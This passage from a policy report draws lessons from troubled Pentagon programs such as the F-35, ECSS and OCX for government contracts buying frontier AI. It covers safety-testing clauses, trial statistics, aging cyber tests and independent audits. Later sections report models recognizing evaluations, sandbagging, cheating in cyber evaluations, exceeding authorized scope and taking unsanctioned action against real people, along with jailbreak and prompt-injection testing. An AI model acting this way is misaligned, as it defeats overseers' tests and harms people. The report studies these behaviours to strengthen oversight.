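The Pentagon's firmest response was to refuse new jets until TR-3 was ready. Lockheed kept building them and parked them at its own facilities. By July 2024, officials thought it too risky to let more than 100 aircraft accumulate there, so they began accepting jets that the services could use for training but not yet for combat.

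In exchange, the Pentagon withheld about $5 million per aircraft. It would release the money in portions as Lockheed met conditions such as showing that the weapons worked or completing the new processor. By May 2025 the Pentagon had accepted 174 of these jets. At $5 million each, it would have withheld about $870 million before any releases.

Withholding part of the payment was a better design than the punctuality fee because payment depended on whether the aircraft worked. It also let the services make some use of incomplete aircraft without treating them as complete. But the government still paid most of the price for fighters that couldn't be used in combat, and it had agreed to take them only when refusing had become awkward. The withheld money may have helped with TR-3, but GAO's figures don't show whether Lockheed finished sooner because of it.

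The Pentagon also could not credibly threaten to buy a different fighter. In October 2026 it agreed on a ten-year framework with Lockheed for at least 850 more F-35s, subject to congressional approval and funding, according to *Pentagon, Lockheed agree to 10-year deal for 850 F-35 jets* (Scanlon, 2026). A supplier expecting an order that large has little reason to worry about $5 million a jet.

### Separating the causes

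Officials promised a result too early in Block 4, ECSS and OCX, but only Block 4 had a detailed list of requirements. Officials settled that list before they knew which capabilities were feasible, so Block 4 fits fairly well with the common explanation, which is that the government often fixes requirements too early. ECSS had almost the opposite problem, because its requirements were vague and only the price was firm. With OCX, the Air Force committed to a price and a schedule before either side understood the security work.

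Late testing seriously harmed the OCX and F-35 programs. The Space Force must have accepted OCX without requiring it to pass the integrated tests that later led to its failure. The Pentagon deliberately bought F-35s while Lockheed was still developing them. By the time testing and inspections revealed parts that cracked early or wore out before their required 8,000 flight hours, many jets with those parts were already in service. Lockheed has delivered every batch of F-35s with formal requests to depart from the contract's specifications. Of 830 distinct departures, 475 were still open in March 2025, and some had been open for 15 years.

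The government's engineering was weak in all three cases. The Air Force could not describe its own logistics, and on OCX it took more than two years to discover how Raytheon was handling open-source code. An Air Force review of OCX also blamed high turnover among government staff. In the F-35 program, officials recorded the risks and repair costs of departures from specification in hundreds of separate documents instead of in the database that tracked the departures. They told GAO that most of the departures were low-risk but couldn't supply data to support this. Without such data, a buyer can't tell which defects justify withholding money.

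The failure to buy data and software rights is harder to assess. F-35 officials told GAO that data and usage rights were among the obstacles to building a shared digital record of the aircraft's design. Having such rights would also make it easier to bring in another company to fix a supplier's software. But at most, rights to the code would have made it cheaper to change course. They would not have shown the Air Force how its logistics staff worked or made OCX pass its tests.

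### Was the type of contract to blame?

Many people who knew ECSS blamed its fixed-price contract. Bliss agreed that a fixed price was wrong for such a large and poorly defined job, but considered it a symptom of deeper problems. That view seems mostly right. When the Air Force finally got good data, it found that the program was still failing. With a cost-plus contract, it might have discovered this in 2008 instead of 2011 and saved a lot of money, but it still would not have known what it wanted.

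OCX was delayed under a cost-plus contract, which suggests that this type of contract doesn't solve the problem by itself. The government had more access to Raytheon's costs than it would have had under a fixed-price contract, and it could change requirements without agreeing on a new price each time. Independent reviewers spotted the delays within two years, but the Air Force played them down, and the program lasted another 14 years. A fixed price might have made Raytheon more careful about its bid, which the Air Force later recognized was far too low. It might equally have led to years of argument over who should pay for the security work.

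Technical difficulty matters too, because private companies have failed at similar work under contracts they chose themselves. Bliss cites business publications that judged two-thirds of comparable corporate software projects in the 1990s unsuccessful. ECSS was also 28 times larger than any other such system, by one conservative Air Force estimate that measured size by connections to other software. But its size was a choice. In the same period, the Navy tried the same kind of software in three pilot projects before introducing it across its organization, and succeeded despite some flaws.

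These cases suggest that oversight and the size of the initial commitment mattered more than the type of contract. The type still affected how the failures unfolded. The fixed price hid CSC's problems, the cost-plus contract let the Air Force keep paying for Raytheon's, and the F-35's incentive fees rewarded whatever the contract measured. Three troubled programs can't establish how often each type of contract works, because root-cause analyses aren't commissioned for contracts that go well.

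### What carries over to hosted AI models

An agency buying access to a hosted model doesn't pay for the model's development or write its specifications. It can also try the finished product before committing much money, so it is unlikely to spend $6 billion before learning that the software doesn't work. The official lesson from OCX, as quoted by GPS World, was to prefer "rapid, incremental capability delivery" to complex "all or nothing" systems. AI developers already deliver quickly and in small steps, so an unrequested upgrade is more likely to cause an agency problems than a three-year delay.

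The government's bargaining power is also different with frontier AI. The F-35 exists because the Pentagon and its allies buy it, so the Pentagon can dictate the aircraft's specifications even when it can't get them delivered on time. A fee withheld by one agency may be too small to influence how a frontier developer designs its next model, but the agency can turn to the developer's competitors, an option the Pentagon doesn't have with the F-35.

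The experience with OCX's security rules applies almost directly to frontier AI contracts. If a contract requires safety test results with every new version of a model, but the agency accepts the first three versions without them, the supplier will stop budgeting for the tests and rival bidders will leave the cost of testing out of their next bids. The agency would do better to require two tests and insist on both than to require ten and waive most.

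Agencies could also copy the withheld payments, with the terms settled before signing. If a new version fails an agreed test, the contract might let the agency hold back 20% of each month's bill until it passes. Meanwhile, the agency could limit the model to tasks unrelated to the failed test, much as the services used their unfinished fighters for training. For example, a model that has become too willing to help with cyberattacks might still translate public documents. The amount withheld should exceed any bonus the supplier could earn by releasing the version early, or the supplier will make the same calculation as Pratt & Whitney.

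An agency that pays per token will learn as little about the supplier's safety testing as the Air Force learned about CSC's work under ECSS's fixed price, so it should require the reports it needs in the original contract and decide in advance who will act on them. On OCX, the independent reviewers were right for years, but their findings made little difference. An AI evaluator's findings should go directly to an official who can suspend the model and who must respond to them in writing.

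Lessons from the older contracts apply most fully when an agency pays an integrator to build a custom system around a model. The government then funds and specifies much of the work, and it can easily repeat the mistakes of ECSS by letting the integrator decide what the system is for. The developer may also replace the model several times before the integrator finishes. The agency should start with one office and a few tasks, as the Navy did with its pilots, and test the complete system there before ordering the rest.

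## What did defense software reforms put in place of fixed requirements, and did they work?

OCX was already more than two years late when Congress ordered a study of Pentagon software buying in its defense policy act for 2018. The Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers led by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, carried out the study. Its report, *Software is Never Done* (2019), concluded that the Pentagon's approach to software took too long, cost too much and exposed troops to unacceptable risk. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DIB Calls for Revamped View of Software Development, Acquisition* (2019) quotes the board as writing that the department "still treats software like hardware."

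A shipyard needs a settled design before it cuts steel, so a navy writes its requirements first and inspects the ship years later. But software needs changes for as long as people use it. The Defense Innovation Board therefore considered speed and cycle time (how long a change takes to reach users) the most important measures of a software program, according to MeriTalk's *Defense Innovation Board Calls for Overhaul in DoD Software Acquisition*. Speed helps safety because a supplier that can release a fix in a day leaves a flaw open for less time. But an update that removes a protection counts the same on a measure of speed as one that adds it.

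### How the Software Acquisition Pathway works

Congress then told the Pentagon to create a separate route for buying software. The Department of Defense's *Operation of the Software Acquisition Pathway* (2020) contains the rules. The Air Force, for example, might use this route to buy software that schedules aircraft repairs.

1. The operational side of the service writes a short statement of needs, in order of priority. It might say that mechanics must be able to see which parts are in stock, without describing any screens. The program skips the Pentagon's usual joint process for approving requirements, which is much slower.
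2. The operational side and the program manager sign a user agreement. It commits units to lend mechanics to try out early versions, and settles who decides on priorities, trade-offs and whether a version is ready for use.
3. The operational side approves its statement of needs. A senior official then checks that this and the user agreement are in place, along with a buying strategy, a test strategy and a cost estimate. Only then does full development begin.
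4. The developers build a minimum viable product, a first version with just enough in it for users to react to. If it isn't good enough for real work, a fuller version must reach a working unit within a year of the first spending.
5. New capabilities follow at least once a year, and security fixes sooner. The developers choose what to build next from a backlog, which is a ranked list of requests and known faults.
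6. Testing continues throughout, with as much automation as possible, and the software reports on its own performance while in use.
7. At least once a year, the users and their commanders assess whether the improvements have been timely and worth the money.

| Left open at the start | What settles it later | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed features | The backlog and users' reactions | Whoever the user agreement names |
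| Order and dates of releases | A roadmap, with at least one release a year | The operational side and the program office |
| Whether a release is ready | Test results and users' acceptance | Whoever the user agreement names |
| Total cost | An estimate, updated every year | The program office |
| Whether to continue | The value assessment | The senior official, with users and the program manager |

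Under these rules, ECSS would have had to give logistics staff working software by about late 2007, and the Air Force would have discovered four years earlier than it did that it hadn't worked out what it wanted. But the rules specify no automatic consequence for missing the one-year deadline, and OCX's tripwires had achieved little because nobody had to act on the warnings.

Like OMB's memoranda, these rules bind only officials, so the program manager has to write a contract that lets the backlog change without renegotiation. One way is to pay for a team's time instead of a list of features. This conflicts somewhat with the government's preference for fixed prices, but a fixed monthly price for a team of a stated size could provide both flexibility and a fixed price. The pathway also directs managers to negotiate for regular delivery of source code, test results and test scripts, which would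 make it easier to replace a supplier that performs badly.

### The orders of 2025 and 2026

The pathway was optional until March 2025, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed the Department of Defense's *Directing Modern Software Acquisition to Maximize Lethality*. According to Wiley Rein's *DOD Mandates Use of Software Acquisition Pathway for Software Development Procurements*, the order made the pathway the preferred route for all software development in weapons and business systems. By default, programs on the pathway must also use other transaction agreements and commercial solutions openings. In a commercial solutions opening, the department describes a problem and companies compete by proposing products to solve it.

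The 2020 rules were for custom software. Defense Acquisition University's *SW Lethality Directive FAQs* (2025) widened the pathway to include configuring software and modifying commercial products, so it can now cover a system that an integrator builds around a frontier model. Such a program starts with fewer fixed terms because the statement of needs leaves the features open and an other transaction agreement comes without the FAR's standard clauses. Any safety requirement therefore has to come from the people negotiating the agreement.

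In November 2025 Hegseth extended the push for speed to everything the Pentagon buys, and renamed the defense acquisition system the "Warfighting Acquisition System". Its aims include a larger industrial base, more authority for the acquisition workforce and as much flexibility as possible, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026). The accompanying strategy makes feedback from troops a formal measure of whether a company's product meets their needs. The department was still revising its rules to match in 2026. In April it amended the instruction that governs all its buying pathways (AFACPO, *New DoWI 5000.02 incorporated into Modernization Process Model v26.04.17*, 2026), and a new instruction on software modernization and reuse took effect on September 8 (Department of War, 2026).

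Hegseth has called for giving troops an "85% solution" today. An official at DISA, the agency that runs the Pentagon's networks, echoed the phrase and told companies that the days of "perfect requirements" were over. This standard is sensible for most features, since repair-scheduling software that does 85% of what mechanics asked for is much better than no software. It is a bad standard for a safeguard that attackers can test repeatedly. If a model refuses 85% of requests for help with a cyberattack, and each rephrased request has an independent 15% chance of success, an attacker who tries ten phrasings has about an 80% chance of getting help at least once.

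The FAR rewrite follows a similar philosophy. The FAR Council wants to remove text that is not "required by statute or essential to sound procurement." Agencies have finished adopting the rewritten parts, according to Wiley Rein's *FAR and DFARS Overhaul* (2026), and the slower process of making them formal rules is well advanced. *FAR Overhaul Rulemaking* counted 20 parts in the June 23 proposals and 16 in the September 18 proposals, with 30 days for public comment on each set, and expected the last set before the end of the year.

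The proposals would also require a review of the rules at least every four years to prevent "wasteful growth" (OMB, 2026). If the council ever adds an AI safety clause to the FAR, officials would have to defend it at each review, which would be easier if Congress had required the clause by law.

### What programs adopted in practice

GAO's 2026 annual review covers 104 of the Pentagon's most expensive weapon programs. Of these, 51 reported using modern software methods, but only three were on the Software Acquisition Pathway, up from none the year before. Two of the three, a missile-warning ground system and a GPS receiver program, moved to it after their five-year prototyping efforts ended. The third, a new infantry combat vehicle, uses it for extra software alongside its main program.

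Those figures understate the pathway's reach because many software programs are too small for GAO's list. The Pentagon counted 57 programs on the pathway in August 2023. Still, the figures suggest that the March 2025 order had changed little in the largest programs about a year later. GAO thinks the pathway matters because the requirements process for other pathways generally doesn't suit software delivered in small pieces, which makes that software harder for officials to oversee.

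GAO also checked 48 programs for practices meant to make quick delivery work. It found that 45 collected user feedback or planned to, but only 13 had or planned a formal user agreement. In the other programs, users can give feedback but have no promise of time to test the product or a say in what happens next. Only 16 programs had or planned a minimum viable product that met all of GAO's criteria. Another 10 had refined their broad needs into a first set of capabilities but had none of the other elements fully in place.

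The program to replace the B-52 bomber's engines describes its software approach as "Agile and Incremental" and shows its work to aircrew every few months. But it isn't developing the aircraft iteratively, because officials say all the flight-critical systems have to work fully from the start. That is reasonable for an engine, and it shows that some requirements have to be met in full from the first version.

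It is harder to find out whether programs on the pathway deliver every year, as they should. They report data to the Pentagon twice a year, but under the rules this data is for judging the pathway and "will not be used for program oversight." GAO found that the average major weapon program now takes more than 12 years to deliver a first capability, but this is a poor test of the reforms because most of that time goes into hardware and many of the programs began before the reforms.

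Security testing lagged too. The Pentagon's rapid prototyping route, called the middle tier of acquisition, gives programs five years to produce something usable. Of 19 such programs, only four had completed or planned the recommended cybersecurity assessments before moving to another route.

Rolling requirements also take more of officials' time than fixed ones, because someone has to re-rank the backlog and judge each release. The Pentagon has been losing the people who would do this. Of the 48 programs, 37 reported staff cuts. One lost 38% of its core team in a year and replaced only a third of those who left. Some programs may therefore have adopted the reforms in name only because they lacked staff time, rather than because they doubted the reforms.

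### Speed and the independent testers

When software requirements aren't fixed in advance, an independent tester has to find out what the software does. The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) fills that role for the Pentagon's most important programs. Congress created the office more than four decades ago because lawmakers were frustrated by how little they were learning about expensive weapons. No weapon can legally enter full production without the office's sign-off, CBS News reported. On the software pathway, the office approves the test strategy of any program on its oversight list.

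In May 2025, Hegseth ordered staff cuts at the Pentagon's operational testing office. Published starting figures vary, but Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that the order cut civilian posts from 126, of which 106 were filled, to 30. The order also ended contractor support within seven days, according to Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). A letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026) criticizing the cuts put the reduction in the testing office's budget at almost 80%. By January 2026, the testing office was back up to 45 civilian posts.

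The department argued that the office duplicated work and slowed things down. Hegseth wrote in the memo that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that did not support "operational agility or resource efficiency," as quoted in Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). He expected to save $300 million a year. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*, former senior defense officials said the cuts could speed up fielding, but at the risk of losing independent oversight.

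GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the changes had streamlined some processes but left the office less able to do its job. The office cut its oversight list from 265 programs in 2024 to 173 in 2025, but its workload still rose from two or three programs per civilian post to nearly four. Staff told GAO that they were now assessing weapons outside their expertise, and that troops were more likely to receive weapons with undocumented faults. They also worried that the services could use the middle tier to avoid tests that the law requires of ordinary programs. In February 2026, the oversight list included only 15 of about 110 middle-tier efforts.

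The staff have an interest in keeping their jobs, and they mostly describe a risk. It is early to expect proof, because a fault that testers miss in 2026 may not appear until someone uses the weapon in combat. A bigger problem for the department's case is that GAO's annual review attributes the slowness of the middle tier mainly to immature technology. Since 2018, 18 of 40 programs entered it with technology that wasn't ready. Removing testers doesn't make technology mature faster, and it may delay the discovery that the technology isn't ready.

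An agency buying frontier AI can lose its testing staff to a single memo, even if its contract reserves the right to test the model for years to come. The agency can reduce that risk by paying an outside evaluator in advance, or by making the supplier's next payment depend on a test result, so that skipping the test delays payment.

### What an AI buyer can borrow

In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) tested the pathway on an invented program for an AI system that combines images, radar and intercepted signals to recommend targets. They followed it through the planning rules alongside an ordinary program for planning fuel-efficient flights, and asked whether the rules were clear enough for officials to know what to do about each of five concerns.

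Lugo and Davis found the rules fully adequate only on testing, and only because they counted separate guidance from the Pentagon's AI office. A program office that knew only the core instruction might therefore test an AI system as if it were ordinary software. The rules were only partly adequate on training data, on security and tracing each release to its components, on maintaining the model, and on human oversight. For example, no rule clearly specified how far a model's performance could fall before the program had to retrain it. The study is limited because one person made all the judgments and no real program was involved. Lugo and Davis also caution that it may apply less well to simpler office uses of AI.

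An agency that hires an integrator to build a product around an AI model can use most of the pathway's seven steps. It could describe the tasks it needs done without naming a model, so that a better model can replace the current one. It could also ask for a working pilot within 60 days, since a year is a long time in this market. The pathway is less suited to an agency that buys only access to a hosted model, because the developer decides what the next version will do and the agency has no backlog to rank.

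The user agreement is probably the most useful thing to copy, because it settles who can declare a new version ready. The pathway gives that decision to users and program staff, who mostly want the new features, so for AI a safety official from outside the program should have to agree as well.

Even so, keeping a safety requirement in a backlog is risky. Suppose the integrator's team can finish ten items each quarter, and a test of whether the system helps with biological weapons ranks eleventh because users reasonably prefer better search and faster answers. If new requests keep the test in eleventh place every quarter, nobody will have run it after two years, yet the supplier will not have breached the contract and no official will have broken a rule.

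The annual value assessment may not catch this, because it measures whether the software is worth the money to its users, and most of the people a misused model would harm are not users. The pathway does have some fixed minimums, such as the existing standards for safety-critical software, but these traditionally apply to systems like flight controls and might not cover a chatbot that gives dangerous advice.

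A standard that is based on the previous version's performance can also fall over time. A contract might require each new version to refuse at least as many harmful requests as the last, with an allowance of one percentage point for random variation. A model that starts by refusing 98% could then lose a point at every update, pass each time, and be at 88% after ten updates. The contract also needs a fixed minimum, for example that no version may fall below 96%.

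An agency can keep a few such minimums outside the backlog. The program office could raise them at any time but would need written consent from an official outside the program to lower one, and any waiver would expire after 90 days. The list has to be short, or officials will get used to signing waivers, as they did with the Pentagon's security rules before OCX. It should also specify the danger and the passing score but not the test questions, which the agency will have to keep replacing.

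## How can a contract require safety testing that still means something a year later?

A minimum standard kept outside the backlog protects an agency only if somebody tests the model against it. If a contract requires every version to refuse at least 96% of requests for help with cyberattacks, it must also specify who writes the test requests, who runs them and when to replace them. Agencies can write a testing duty in five main ways.

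| Form of duty | Sample wording |
|---|---|
| Score on a named test | "Each version shall refuse at least 98% of the requests in Test Set A, version 1." |
| Process | "Before each release, the supplier shall test for cyber and biological misuse under its written safety policy, and keep the records for three years." |
| Disclosure | "Within five days of each release, the supplier shall report every safety test it ran on that version, with the number of trials, the settings and all failures." |
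| Access | "The supplier shall give the agency's chosen tester each version, with safeguards on and off, at least 20 working days before officials use it." |
| Acceptance test set by a named body | "The agency shall accept a version only if it passes the testing body's current test. The body shall revise the test every six months, with 60 days' notice of new dangers or passing scores." |

A required score on a named test, like the earlier example of 1,000 cyberattack requests, meets all four conditions for an enforceable requirement when the contract is signed but loses its value as the test ages.

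A duty to follow a process stays relevant much longer, because a requirement to "test for cyber misuse" covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. But it meets the other conditions poorly. A supplier that asks its model 20 easy questions has arguably tested for cyber misuse, and the agency sees only the records the supplier kept.

When a contract requires a company to disclose test results, the agency can easily tell whether a report arrived, but not whether it is complete. In Fortune (2026), Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy complained that the account of one test for false answers in the system card for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (the technical report published with the model) "doesn’t even include the number of test items." Companies can also rerun a test under different conditions until the score improves, so the contract should require the results of every run. Even then, a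 company that reports a terrible result has met its duty to disclose, so the report helps only if an official has the power to act on it.

A right of access is easy to enforce because it is clear whether the tester was given access, and testers can change their methods at any time. But such a right, like the right to assess models in GSA's clause, doesn't require the model to meet any standard.

A revised acceptance test comes closest to satisfying all four conditions throughout the contract. At any moment it is as definite as a named test, and an outsider runs it before the agency pays. But the supplier must agree to meet standards it hasn't seen yet. That is a lot to ask, so an agency should use this test only for a few grave dangers and rely on access and disclosure for everything else.

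### What 300 clean trials show

Suppose a model gives dangerous help on a fraction *p* of the test's requests, its failure rate. The chance that *n* independent trials are all clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If all *n* are clean, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%. Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the bound is roughly 3/*n*. To show a failure rate below 1%, an agency therefore needs about 300 clean trials, and to show one below 0.1% it needs about 3,000.

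A percentage means little without the number of trials. OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra went beyond its authorized scope in 0% of cases on a test of difficult or impossible tasks, compared with 48% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a big improvement, but no failures in 50 trials would be compatible with a true rate as high as nearly 6%, while no failures in 1,000 trials would be compatible with a rate only as high as 0.3%.

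Requiring a perfect score is also hard on suppliers. A model with a true failure rate of 0.5%, well inside a 1% limit, has only a 22% chance of getting through 300 trials without a failure. To pass 95% of the time, a model could fail only about once in 5,800 requests. A longer test that tolerates some failures is fairer. With about 1,050 trials and no more than five failures, the agency can still conclude that the rate is below 1%, and the model with the 0.5% failure rate passes 57% of the time.

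Retakes make a test easier to pass. A model that fails exactly 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of completing 300 trials without a failure. If the supplier can submit five slightly different versions, the chance that at least one passes rises to about 22%. The contract should limit retakes or count failures across all attempts.

The formula also assumes independent trials. If a test has 30 kinds of attack in ten wordings each, and the model responds the same way to all ten wordings of an attack, the agency has only 30 independent trials, and the upper bound is nearly 10%.

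Even a perfect bound applies only to requests like those in the test. Three hundred typed questions in English provide little evidence of how the model behaves in Korean, or when it can run programs and send email by itself. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings." Attackers also look for settings where the model fails, and they can keep trying. Against a model with a 1% failure rate, 300 independent attempts have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Some of OpenAI's tests account for this by giving an automated attacker a limited number of attempts and counting the model as successful only if it withstands all of them. An agency could use the same scoring rule for the most serious risks.

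### How quickly tests age

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can carry out cyberattacks on simulated computer networks called cyber ranges. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI reported that the model succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average.

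The institute then built a series of harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no planted way in, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the range took five months to design, build and secure. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in June, failed every time, but GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

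AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for these runs, and a setup error gave the models extra starting access. The results therefore show what the models can do, but not that an ordinary user could get them to do it. They are still a warning for someone drafting a contract. If an agency had signed a contract in April requiring special controls on any model able to finish The Last Ones, the clause would have singled out one exceptional model. By December, even on Zero Energy, GPT-6 Astra and its successor differed only in the time and money each needed.

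AISI also estimates the length of cyber tasks that models can complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long the tasks take human experts. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At the faster pace, the length would grow almost sixfold in a year and more than fiftyfold over a 27-month agreement like OpenAI's with GSA. Revising a cyber test once a year is probably too slow, though tests of whether a model gives accurate pension advice can presumably wait longer.

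The contract should also specify how much computing power the tester may use, because AISI found that raising the limit changes how capable a model appears. The median solution of Zero Energy cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 with GPT-6 Astra, so a test capped at $100 per attempt would have missed at least half of each model's solutions.

Tests of safeguards also become less useful over time. OpenAI retired two of its tests for prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in a document or web page hijack a model, because recent models scored too close to the maximum for the tests to be informative. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the answers had leaked into Astra's training data, so it built a new test set from 20 more recent flaws.

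### Training for the test, and noticing it

Tests can leak by accident, but a supplier may also train a model on a test it knows the agency will use. The model then learns to refuse the 1,000 requests in that test but may still help with a harmful request that isn't in it. OpenAI checks for this in its own jailbreak tests, which use prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Half of the prompts come from an automated attacker that OpenAI kept out of training.

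OpenAI wrote those prompts to defeat its earlier models, so it expected those models to do badly on them. A contract rule that each new version must do at least as well as the last would be very easy to satisfy on such a test. The tester should instead write new attacks against both versions.

Models can also recognize that they are being tested. Nolan (2025), in *‘I think you’re testing me’*, reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often did so, and that it told researchers it would prefer them to be honest about what was happening. In its system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI reports more signs of this awareness than in GPT-6 Astra, according to Mowshowitz's commentary on the card, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). The evaluation group Apollo Research had already found such signs in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples at high reasoning effort, Forkast reported.

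A tester can't assume that a model behaves the same way when it recognizes a test, although it may. If a model recognized 41.1% of 300 clean trials, the agency would have only about 177 trials of how it behaves when it doesn't recognize the test, and the upper bound on its failure rate in that condition would rise from 1% to 1.7%. If it recognized all of them, the agency would know nothing about how it behaves in that condition. The true share may well be higher than testers can measure, because they mostly count cases where the model mentions the test in its written reasoning. Mowshowitz believes that GPT-6 Astra often recognized tests without saying so, and thinks it is safe to assume that future Astra models will always recognize them unless OpenAI changes course. That prediction is a critic's extrapolation, but an agency planning a three-year contract should take it seriously.

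Tests of dangerous abilities have the opposite weakness, since a model might do badly on purpose. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could underperform without detection when researchers told it to, though this doesn't show that the model tends to do so unprompted.

An agency can make its tests harder for a model to recognize by basing them on its officials' past work, with personal details removed, and running them on the system officials use. The tester also has to remove signs of who is running the test. When AISI put an open-source AI agent in an isolated environment, the agent worked out the institute's name and a human operator's identity despite the precautions. The contract can require the tester to report separately on trials where the model mentioned a test. If a model refuses 99% of dangerous requests in those trials and 90% in the rest, the agency shouldn't accept an average of the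 two.

### What an audit adds

An auditor can examine how the supplier builds, tests and releases a model, as well as the model's answers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent experts with access to confidential information verify developers' claims about safety and security. It sets out four "AI Assurance Levels" (AALs), each giving more confidence than the one below.

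| Level | Length | Access | Rough cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions, with filters on or off, and some internal documents | $300,000 to $600,000 | Differences between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some of the model's internal workings, test logs, incident records and staff interviews | $1 million or more | Problems in areas the auditors didn't sample, and long-running concealment |
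| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, staff and relevant decisions | Several million dollars a year | Extremely sophisticated deception |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Hardware checks and surprise inspections as well | Several million dollars a year | Methods of evasion unknown to the auditors |

The paper recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. In January 2026 it judged AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. The cost figures are rough estimates. Several contributors work for organizations that evaluate AI systems, such as METR and Apollo Research, so the proposal would create business for their field.

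An AAL-1 audit would cost 15% to 30% of a $2 million order, and few agencies would pay that. If GSA bought one audit of each leading model and 20 agencies split the bill, each would pay $15,000 to $30,000 per audit. Agencies would still have to test their own configurations, because developers maintain many versions of a model. An audit of the public Claude might reveal little about a version with different safeguards for national security customers. At AAL-2, auditors check that the model they examined is the one in use, and an agency could require that check in its contract without requiring the rest of AAL-2.

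Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion can become misleading "within days or weeks" because suppliers constantly adjust models, filters and the tools a model can use. They want each finding to state the assumptions behind it and to lapse automatically when one of them fails. Matters that change slowly, such as who in the company can approve a release, would get a deep review once or twice a year. A new release or a serious incident would trigger its own review, and software would continuously monitor settings that change daily.

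A contract could attach a separate expiry condition to each finding in an audit report. If any change voided the whole report, it could expire before the auditors finished writing it. With separate conditions, replacing a supplier's malware filter would void only the finding about that filter, and the agency would order a new test. The finding about release approvals would stand.

According to the paper, if a supplier refuses to show auditors certain records and gives no adequate reason, the auditors should draw an adverse conclusion, as financial auditors do. The contract could treat such a refusal as a failed test, so that the supplier gains nothing by hiding a bad result.

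### Who could test for the buyer

In the United States, the obvious body to name in a contract is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. Under its earlier name, the US AI Safety Institute, it worked with its British counterpart to test OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before their release in 2024. In 2026 the two bodies jointly assessed the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model. CAISI doesn't sell AI or depend on suppliers for its income. But it answers to the same administration that buys the models, so a later government could weaken its tests or use them against a company it disliked.

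An executive order of June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), the order disclaims any licensing requirement but results in a licensing system in practice. The detailed terms are not public, and The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. The government's influence can go beyond early access. In one early case, OpenAI previewed a model's capabilities to the government and then, at the government's request, released it first to a small group of trusted partners, according to the company's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026).

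A voluntary framework gives a contracting officer no rights. The supplier can withdraw, and the officer may never see the results. An agency could fix both problems by requiring the supplier to submit each major version to CAISI and to let CAISI share its findings with the agency. Thirty days is enough for a short AAL-1 assessment but not for AAL-2.

Publishing test results also takes time. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13, OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on November 17, and AISI's results came out on December 1. An agency relying on AISI's published results could have adopted the model during those last two weeks without knowing about Zero Energy.

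AISI has been testing models since 2023 and examined more than 30 frontier systems in its first two years or so. It is the natural choice for British departments, and American agencies can read what it publishes. The work is demanding. AISI found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so testers have to read what a model did as well as record its score. During one routine cyber evaluation, AI agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organizations. If a specialist institute can lose control of a test, an ordinary agency shouldn't run dangerous tests with the safeguards off.

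Agencies are better at testing for failures in their own work. A benefits office knows which wrong answer would cost a claimant money, and it can check whether a model reveals one person's file to another. To run these tests, it needs a few hundred realistic cases and someone with time to grade the answers.

Private firms can fill some of the gap between these two kinds of tester. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* measured the model's ability to find and exploit flaws in real software and hardware. Its success rate was 63% on the easy challenges and 39% on the hard ones, compared with 14% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any of the "Elite" challenges. A buyer should look for tests with unsolved levels like this one, because they can still measure progress once models solve nearly all the easy challenges.

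An auditor that depends on suppliers for its income has a reason to go easy on them. Brundage and colleagues propose disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods before people move between auditors and AI companies, and, from AAL-3 upwards, payment by someone other than the audited company. Government buyers can adopt third-party payment immediately by paying the auditor themselves.

### Secret questions, published standards

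Testers have good reason to keep their questions secret, because suppliers can't train a model on questions they have never seen. But a supplier can fairly object that it can't price or prepare for a standard it doesn't know. Secrecy also gives officials room for abuse. If nobody outside the government can see why a model failed, a company that has offended the administration may fail more often than its rivals.

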